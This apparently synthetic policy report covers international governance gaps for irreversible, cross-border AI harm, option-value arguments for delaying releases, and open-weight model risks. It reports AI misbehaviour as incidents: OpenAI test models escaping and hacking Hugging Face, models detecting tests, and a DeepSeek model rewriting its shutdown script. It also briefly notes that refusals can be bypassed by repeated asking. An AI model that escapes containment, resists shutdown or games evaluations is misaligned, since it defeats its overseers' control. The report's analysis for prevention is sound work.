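# Preventing irreversible, cross-border AI harm: the missing international approach and what one would need

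## What exists between states and what is missing

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through national law, but AI systems cross borders as easily as other software. Cross-border harm is harm to people in one state from an AI system developed, run or misused in another. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be unrealistically expensive or slow. When harm is both cross-border and irreversible, the affected state usually had no say over the system, and compensation cannot undo the damage. Since 2023 states have set up several bodies and meetings to discuss the problem, most of them at the United Nations (UN), but by early December 2026 they had not agreed on how to prevent such harm.

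Suppose a company in the United States trains a model. A customer in a second country runs it on rented servers there as an agent, a program that can act on its own, and the agent breaks into a bank in Barbados and destroys its records. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, discussed a similar case at a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she agreed that an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. No rule between states currently provides for either the payment or the switch.

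The American company answers to American law, and to European Union (EU) law for what it sells in the EU. No general treaty obliges its government to tell Barbados anything. The state where the servers are located probably owes Barbados due diligence, a duty under international law to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to other states. But states dispute how far that duty extends in cyberspace, and no text that all three states have accepted specifies what steps it requires for AI, such as checking an agent before it runs or disconnecting one that misbehaves. Barbados can call on a national or sectoral incident response team for computer security emergencies, go to court, or protest through its diplomats. Its neighbours, whose banks may run the same software, have no general right to a warning.

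Parts of this have already happened. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). On 31 July, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, passed on OpenAI's finding that the models had reached more outside organisations than the company first reported, including customers of other AI infrastructure services (*OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). ThaiCERT relied on OpenAI's own disclosures, and no treaty entitled Thailand to more. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

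### Models, agents and the case for acting early

Few organisations can build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, estimated that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. Companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so for nearly every other state, frontier models are foreign products.

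Developers usually keep their frontier models closed, so customers send requests over the internet and never get a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can copy, run and alter it. The panel judged that the developer of a closed model has the greatest ability to curb misuse, though still not enough, and the developer of an open-weight model almost none. An order to the developer can stop a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight one. The panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools available to it. Agents can be built on either kind of model, and they shorten the time between a mistake and its consequences because no person has to carry out each step.

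In the Barbados case, preventing would mean testing the agent before release and refusing to run it if it breaks into computers when it should not. Responding would mean cutting it off, warning other banks and restoring the records from backups. Compensating would mean deciding who pays. Most law deals with accidents through compensation, which is enough for many of them, since the prospect of paying also makes companies careful. Compensation works poorly if the records have no backup, if the bill exceeds what the company owns, or if nobody can prove whose agent it was. States have hardly begun to build a preventive framework, meaning agreed rules and procedures that apply before harm occurs.

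### The United Nations track

The UN's work on AI governance began in earnest in 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body. In 2024 all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to closer cooperation on AI, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Resolution 79/325 established both. According to the UN, the panel assesses the evidence each year and presents it at the Dialogue, so that governments with little expertise can argue from the same facts as other governments.

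The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report's most useful idea for prevention is the "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they take consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act. The panel also explained why the evidence comes slowly. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely choose which results government experts see. Some models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed internal risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. Across jurisdictions,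 the panel found "no unified deployed mechanism for risk management" and no comparable evaluation standards.

This statement of the gap is about as authoritative as any that exists, since the panel's members come from every region and include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. They endorsed the text as a broad consensus, not line by line. Their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel can document that common standards are missing but cannot propose them.

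Proposals were left to the Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations (2026) had announced it as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share practices, a mandate that does not include negotiation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

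The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" recorded by the co-chairs. The first is that AI holds promise for development as long as countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN is a suitable place to convene. None of the four contains a limit on what models may do, a duty to warn, or a procedure for stopping a dangerous system. Guterres had opened with four priorities, which IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists as safety, red lines, capacity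 and transparency. Only capacity clearly carried over into the areas of convergence, which do not include red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that states agree must never occur.

The Security Council addressed the dangers more directly on 23 September 2026, when France, which held the presidency, convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The speakers' requests, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), show what is still missing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards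 for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging threats. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify compliance.

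Altman and Amodei run companies that such standards would bind, and companies often prefer one set of rules to many, so both have an interest in supporting common standards. Their support still makes it harder to argue that industry would refuse common rules outright. The US government was more resistant. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In any case, the briefing could not create obligations.

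### The framework proposed at Bridgetown

Two months later, Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. The organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. At the close, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the US domestic standard of the same name. allAfrica lists six elements of the proposed framework: shared safety measures, similar testing methods, clear safeguards and standards, a minimum level of transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models, and help for every country to put the rest into practice.

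Guterres wants the framework within a year and suggests starting with an agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A serious incident is one in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm, as the relevant rule defines it, and a near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. On 24 November he repeated the proposal to the Security Council, calling for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for the companies that build them, on the model of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief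 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The proposed AI framework would not have the legal force of the aviation and nuclear safety regimes it is compared to, which rest on treaties and on regulators with power over manufacturers and operators. Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described it as something countries can use to build their own national safety infrastructure (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

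There are good reasons to keep the framework voluntary and let each state apply it at home. It needs no ratification, and a government that rejects "global governance" might still use common test methods. Guterres said at Bridgetown that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country. But a framework that each state applies at home is most useful against harm that starts in that state. In the Barbados case, the useful measures would have to come from the United States or the state with the servers, and a voluntary text gives Barbados no right to demand them from either. The framework's value in such cases therefore depends largely on whether the "independent evaluation and oversight" in the fifth element would cover models in the countries that build them, with or without those countries' consent. The proposal leaves that open, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026,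 before the next Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

Even support for the existing UN bodies has since become contentious. In the week of the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution backing the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports 42. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that it tried to steer a separate UN process before talks in that process had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The draft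 concerns development, technology transfer and the UN's coordinating role, so the vote is weak evidence of what states would accept on safety. But it suggests that a UN text on AI can lose much of its support because of who drafted it and where. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December.

### The arrangements side by side

Outside the UN, the most recent addition is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries agreed to found on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among its members. China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance in AI. The United States and China have also made a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents. Norway and Finland launched a call for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly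 a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. By the time of the summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed France's Paris Call for AI Security.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists older texts, including the African Union's continental AI strategy and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The G7 group of rich democracies wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI that states outside Europe may join.

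| Arrangement | Members | Binding force | Risks covered | Does it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving all UN members | None | AI risks and benefits in general | Supplies evidence only |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; 163 delegations in 2026 | None | AI in general, with weight on development and rights | No, it is a forum |
| UN Security Council briefing | 15 Council members | None, although the Council can bind states by resolution | Frontier AI and international security | No |
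| AI Risk Management Framework (proposed) | All UN members, if they take it up | None intended | Civilian AI safety, advanced models above all | Yes, if states apply it |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 founding signatories | Founding agreement between governments | AI cooperation and governance in general | No procedure among its stated aims |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Binding on those states | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law; parties may exempt national security | Partly, through risk assessment |
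| EU rules on AI | 27 EU states | Binding on companies selling in the EU | Health, safety, rights and, for the largest models, systemic risk | Yes, for the EU market |
| US–China deal on incidents | United States and China | Between the two governments only | AI incidents | Mainly once an incident has begun |
| Norway–Finland call | 32 states and the European Commission | None | Frontier models | Only if signatories carry it out |
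| Paris Call | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | None | AI security | Only if signatories carry it out |
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations | 28 states and the EU at Bletchley; fewer at Seoul | None | Frontier AI, including catastrophic misuse | States an intention to cooperate on testing |
| G7 code of conduct | G7 governments, for use by developers anywhere | Voluntary | Advanced AI, from design to use | Yes, where a developer follows it |
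| African Union strategy | 55 African states | None | AI development and governance in Africa | Only through national policy |

None of the arrangements with near-universal membership are legally binding, and the binding ones have few members or cover a narrow subject. The EU's rules come closest to legally binding prevention. They can also help people outside the EU indirectly, because a developer that makes a model safer for Europe may well sell the same model elsewhere. But the rules create no obligations to non-members such as Barbados, and they do not cover a model that its developer keeps off the European market.

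### What no arrangement provides

The most basic gap is that states have no common limits on AI. They could set these as red lines or as capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a model triggers agreed safeguards or a halt. Thresholds only work with pre-release evaluation, or testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before others can use it, and the tests must give comparable results in different countries. The Council of Europe convention comes close to common limits by requiring each party to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but each party makes that assessment alone, so one state may allow what its neighbour forbids. Developers set most of the thresholds now in use for frontier models.

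States also have no general duty to warn others that an AI system is about to harm them or has begun to. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems on its market to report serious incidents, but only to European authorities. Two independent incident databases, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the other at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), help people learn from past cases but don't warn of imminent or ongoing harm. Parties to the Council of Europe convention are to exchange information on significant effects "as appropriate", so the state that holds the information decides what is appropriate. The openness about near misses that Guterres wants would also help people learn from past cases. A duty to warn has to specify who must be told, by when and what the warning must contain at a minimum, and the six elements of his framework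 specify none of these.

States have also not agreed on who may demand that a dangerous system be halted, on what evidence, how quickly the host state must act, or who decides when the system may run again. The most concrete idea so far is Mottley's kill switch, which she wants as a condition of sale so that a small state can tell its supplier to stop the system. That would protect Barbados from a model it has bought and depends on, but not from an agent attacking from servers abroad. To stop that agent, Barbados would need the cooperation of a government that has sold it nothing and so is not bound by any such condition. With an open-weight model, there may be no supplier to instruct, and every state with a copy on its territory would have to act.

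Funding is also missing, and without it the other duties would mostly go unfulfilled. A capacity constraint is a state's lack of the staff, money, computing power, institutions or access needed to carry out a duty. Gill gave the example that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. One answer is a graduated duty, whose content or start date depends on what a state can do or on the help it receives, but someone has to fund that help. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants at Bridgetown suggested regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more but doesn't oblige any of them to pay. The shortage already affects participation in the talks. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because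 nobody had secured the resources for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

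## Deciding which harms are irreversible enough to prevent in advance

Compensation and repair are enough for many AI accidents, so a preventive framework only has to cover the harms they cannot put right. The word "irreversible" does not identify those harms by itself. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. For example, someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back.

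### Four ways in which a harm can be irreversible

Some acts cannot be undone, whether or not they ever cause damage. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a researcher publishes a method of attack, other people have copies and the publisher can no longer prevent the damage they might do. Publishing a security fix can also reveal the weakness it repairs. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

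In other cases, most plainly death, nobody can repair the damage, even when the act that caused it is easy to reverse. A hospital can switch off a faulty triage system in a minute, but that doesn't help a patient who has already died.

A process can also become impossible to stop once it has begun. A program that copies itself from machine to machine may soon spread to more networks than any authority can reach, even if technicians could clean each machine individually. An AI system that permanently escaped human control would be the extreme case. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for proof of safety in advance because fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to such a loss of control.

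Undoing a harm may be possible but too expensive. A bank that has lost its electronic records could rebuild them from paper statements and its customers' own copies. A large bank in a rich country might manage that in a few months, while a small one might fail before it finished. The same harm can therefore be reversible in the state where the developer is based and irreversible in Barbados, and a rule based on what the developer's home state could undo would not cover it.

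| What nobody can undo | Example | Last chance to prevent it | What helps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Publishing weights or a method of attack | Before publication | Offering the model as a hosted service first |
| The damage | Deaths | Before the damage, even if the system is already running | Exposing fewer people at once |
| The process | A program that copies itself | Before it starts, or while it is still small | Separating networks from one another |
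| The expense | Rebuilding destroyed records from paper | Before the damage | Backups, spare equipment, money set aside |

A single event can combine several of these. For example, a developer publishes a model's weights, someone uses a copy to launch an attack that spreads by itself, and the attack cuts power to hospitals. Only action taken before the weights are published is certain to prevent this, although the case is grave entirely because of what happens to the hospitals.

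### Size, speed, spread and detectability

Many irreversible harms are trivial, such as the loss of a holiday photograph. Whether a harm deserves prevention in advance also depends on how large it is, how fast it happens, how widely it spreads and how easy it is to detect.

How large a harm is depends on the state that suffers it. An outage that a large economy absorbs can stop every bank on a small island. A harm's speed matters only relative to the speed of the response. If a bank takes two days to notice an intruding agent, another day to find out who operates it, and three more to get the host state to act, an agent that erases the backups on the second day finishes well before anyone stops it. A harm that spreads widely is harder to recover from because neighbouring states that might have lent technicians need them at home. The response can't begin until someone notices the harm, so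 a slow harm that nobody notices can be as hard to stop as a fast one. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, even the company at first underestimated how many outside organisations its models had reached.

States should prevent a harm in advance if it is irreversible in at least one of the ways described above, if it would be grave for at least one state, and if the irreversible part would be over before that state could notice and respond. If the harm also crosses a border, national rules alone will not be enough. If the affected state would have time to respond, a good warning system may be enough, and less burdensome than limits on release. A short power cut usually does not meet these conditions, tampered medical data that nobody checks for a year may meet them, and a forged land register falls in between, depending on who still has an unaltered copy.

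The test is easy to apply after a harm has happened, but the developer has to decide before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the logic of such decisions for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, independently in the same year, considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much later generations will value it. The usual method is to estimate the average costs and benefits and build if the benefits are larger. This ignores the value of waiting. Someone who waits can still build next year, but someone who builds cannot restore the land, whatever they learn later. The benefits of building should therefore exceed the costs by a margin. The OECD describes this value of waiting, called "quasi-option value", as the value of the information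 gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, not on risk aversion, and it is zero when there is no opportunity to learn.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A developer can release a model that brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is an 8% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it causes harm worth 200 units that nobody can stop. Releasing it now is worth

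20 − 0.08 × 200 = 20 − 16 = 4.

That is more than zero, so the usual method favours release. But suppose the developer can wait one period and find out whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the developer releases it and gets the second period's benefit. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps it back. Waiting is worth

0.92 × 10 = 9.2.

Waiting gives up half the possible benefit and is still worth more than twice as much as releasing now.

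Suppose instead that the developer offers the same model through a service it can shut down. A dangerous model does 20 units of harm in the first period, the developer then stops it, and the first period's benefit of 10 remains. Releasing now is worth

0.92 × 20 + 0.08 × (10 − 20) = 18.4 − 0.8 = 17.6,

and waiting is still worth only 9.2. With the same 8% chance of danger, the developer should wait in one case and release at once in the other.

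Let *p* be the chance of danger. If nobody can stop the harm, releasing now is worth 20 − 200*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*, so waiting is better when *p* is above 10/190, or about 5.3%. Releasing now has a negative value only when *p* is above 10%, so between 5.3% and 10% a developer following the usual method would release when it ought to delay. For the version that the developer can shut down, waiting is better only when *p* is above 50%.

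All this assumes that the developer learns something by waiting. If it has learned nothing after one period, releasing then is worth 10 − 16 = −6, so it would not release and would get 0, which is worse than the 4 from releasing now. With an imperfect test, the value of waiting falls in between. A test that never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models must catch about two-thirds of them for waiting to beat immediate release. It is doubtful that current tests are that good, given the UN scientific panel's warning that some models may recognise when they are being tested. A state that asks for a delay should therefore be able to name the test it wants to run in the meantime.

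*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists call "option value." The first is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, this is 9.2, because waiting without learning is worth nothing. The second is the net gain from waiting rather than acting now, which is 9.2 − 4 = 5.2. A regulator needs the second number to judge how large the losses from a delay can be before it stops being worthwhile.

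The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and some other simple cases. It can fail when a decision-maker can choose any amount of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Publishing a model's weights fits the all-or-nothing case fairly well, because a developer either publishes a given set of weights or does not.

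The example also shows how a national decision can go wrong even if everyone calculates correctly. Suppose all the benefits go to the state where the developer is based, and nine-tenths of the harm falls abroad. That state counts a possible loss of only 20 units, so releasing now is worth 20 − 0.08 × 20 = 18.4 to it, compared with 9.2 for waiting. Its government has no selfish reason to delay, although the world would be better off if it did. Better risk assessment would not change this, but an agreement that made the developer's state count foreign losses could.

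### The precautionary principle and its critics

Lawyers have a related rule, the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on environment and development in 1992. If there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action, and it leaves room to reject measures that cost too much. Principle 15 concerns only the environment, so states would have to agree to apply it to AI, but the reasoning behind it is not limited to the environment. San Francisco's version of the principle also covers the health of citizens, and Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that the concept matters in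 public health and medicine too.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed two more precise principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This puts Arrow and Fisher's reasoning in legal form. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he based it on people's tendency to underrate very large losses, politicians' reluctance to pay now for benefits in the distant future, and the difference between risks with known probabilities and those without. These reasons support precaution against a harm too large for a society to recover from, even if regulators would learn nothing by waiting.

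A loss can also be irreversible in a way that option value does not capture. Sunstein's example is the extinction of a species, which may not be an infinite loss but still differs in kind from anything offered in exchange. Deaths raise the same difficulty. Valuing them at 200 units makes the calculation possible, but people may reasonably disagree about that number and therefore about the result.

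Sunstein is also among the principle's best-known critics. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) accepts weak versions such as Rio's but objects to stronger ones, which demand precaution whenever an activity might cause harm. Sunstein (2003) sums up the strong version as "better safe than sorry". Every choice might cause harm, including the choice to do nothing, so a government that applied the strong version consistently could not choose anything. Open-weight models are an example. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards had made American frontier models refuse to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Publishing such a model helps attackers and withholding it leaves some victims without help, so a rule against all possible harm would forbid both.

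The reply is to treat irreversibility as a drawback that large enough benefits can outweigh. But this does not protect against exaggeration. In the example, raising the harm from 200 to 2,000 units lowers the probability of harm at which waiting becomes the better choice from 5.3% to 0.5%, so anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can justify any delay. Anyone who asks for a delay should therefore explain how the model could cause the harm, as well as what the delay would reveal.

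A dispute in June 2026 shows what can happen without such a requirement. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew them from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company understood it to rest on a narrow method of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but it argued that recalling models on these grounds would halt almost every new frontier model, since no developer's safeguards are perfect. The company had money at stake, and the government may have known more than it said, but the objection is still a good one because regulators cannot use a flaw that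 every model has to decide which models to recall.

Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help doctors treat patients this year, some patients will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. This is a strong objection to a rule that considers only the irreversible harms of release, but a weaker one to a comparison that also counts the deaths caused by delay. In the example, releasing at once would be right if the first period's benefit were worth more than 15.2 units instead of 10, even with an unstoppable harm of 200. A developer may also be able to prevent some of the deaths by giving hospitals access before a general release, while it keeps testing the model.

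Rules can be hard to reverse as well. The OECD points out that policy costs may be irreversible, for example when a rule makes firms buy equipment that has no other use. A treaty that bans a type of model could stay in force for years after the evidence has changed, because amending it needs the consent of many states. Temporary measures avoid most of this. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned 18 days after it was withdrawn, though it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government. A measure that lapses unless states renew it could end too early because nobody got round to renewing it, but this is a minor drawback for a delay meant to last only until test results are in.

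### Open-weight release

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 on the day the order arrived because every customer used it through the company's own systems or those of its partners. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the cyberattack risks of open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor use, ban users or improve safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a task, AISI got past the refusal without undoing the training, by asking again a few times.

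So publishing a model's weights can never be undone. By the test above, that alone is no reason to prevent it, because most open-weight models cannot do anything grave enough to matter. But if a model can break into well-defended networks or help someone make a biological weapon, the answers to the test's other questions also favour prevention. The harm could be large and fast, copies can run in any country, and AISI points out that users can run them on private systems where nobody can monitor them.

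How soon such abilities become available to everyone depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has tested several Chinese models, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports its results for one of them. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 existing benchmarks. The methods differ, but most identify the closed model that an open one matches and count the months between their releases.

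| Tester | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
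| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | General, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | General, private tests | 8 to 10 |

Open-weight models lag the frontier by roughly half a year, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The trend is unclear. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber abilities fell from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly. Open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public test of finding software flaws, but Epoch AI's broader index put it six or seven months behind. AISI also cautions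 that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The lag gives states some time for prevention. When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders have perhaps half a year to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The downloadable model will probably be cheap to run as well. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a full run cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

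Open weights also have real benefits. AISI lists privacy, low cost, adaptation to local needs, some kinds of safety research, and the fact that no provider can change or withdraw a model that a user already has. The US government saw the power to recall Fable 5 as a safeguard, but that power gave any hospital or ministry abroad that relied on the model a reason to want a copy that no foreign government could switch off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an argument by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos' point is strongest in the places that most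 concern this report, where hospitals and banks have few security staff, but it supports restricting only dangerous abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that even Anthropic, which sells closed models and would gain from a ban on open ones, opposes blanket bans.

Releasing a model in stages keeps much of the benefit and delays the irrevocable step of publishing the weights. In the invented example, the developer could first offer the model as a service, at half the usual benefit, and publish the weights in the second period if the model turns out to be safe. If the service reveals any danger in time, this is worth 0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × (5 − 20) = 12.6, which is better than either publishing at once or waiting without any release. Z.ai did something similar in August 2026. It gave selected security partners access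 to GLM-5.3 and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, which is a short time to learn much.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 with a new policy under which approval for a hosted service no longer implies approval to publish the weights, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes. The safety organisation Concordia AI had just found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of test cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. Published weights come without the filters, so a hosted trial can make a model look safer than its weights will be. DeepSeek therefore plans to test models without those safeguards before it publishes them, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

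*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's policy sorts each model by comparing it with others. DeepSeek may publish a model that is less risky than the strongest open-weight model already available. If the model matches or exceeds that one but remains below the closed frontier, DeepSeek requires extra safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee, and it considers a staged release. DeepSeek will publish a model at the frontier only if its analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and a red line.

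For a single company, the comparison makes sense, because a weaker model adds little to the danger from a stronger one that is already public. If many companies use it, the accepted level of danger could rise but never fall. Each time one developer publishes a more dangerous model, the others may publish anything up to that level with fewer checks, and no one can recall the model that raised it. DeepSeek intends to record the cumulative risk as well as what each model adds, but other developers have no duty to do the same. Government controls also have to come early because published models can't be recalled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Under DeepSeek's policy, a committee of at least seven of the company's own staff makes the final decision on publication,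 and the states where people will run the copies have no vote.

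## How AI failures and attacks spread through essential services

Power companies, water utilities, banks, telephone networks and hospitals around the world buy software from many of the same suppliers. A fault at one supplier can stop services in dozens of countries on the same day, and an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used product can exploit it in all of those countries. Technicians usually restore service within days. A preventive framework needs to cover the cases where they cannot, which requires understanding how those cases arise and whether AI makes them more likely.

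### The CrowdStrike outage

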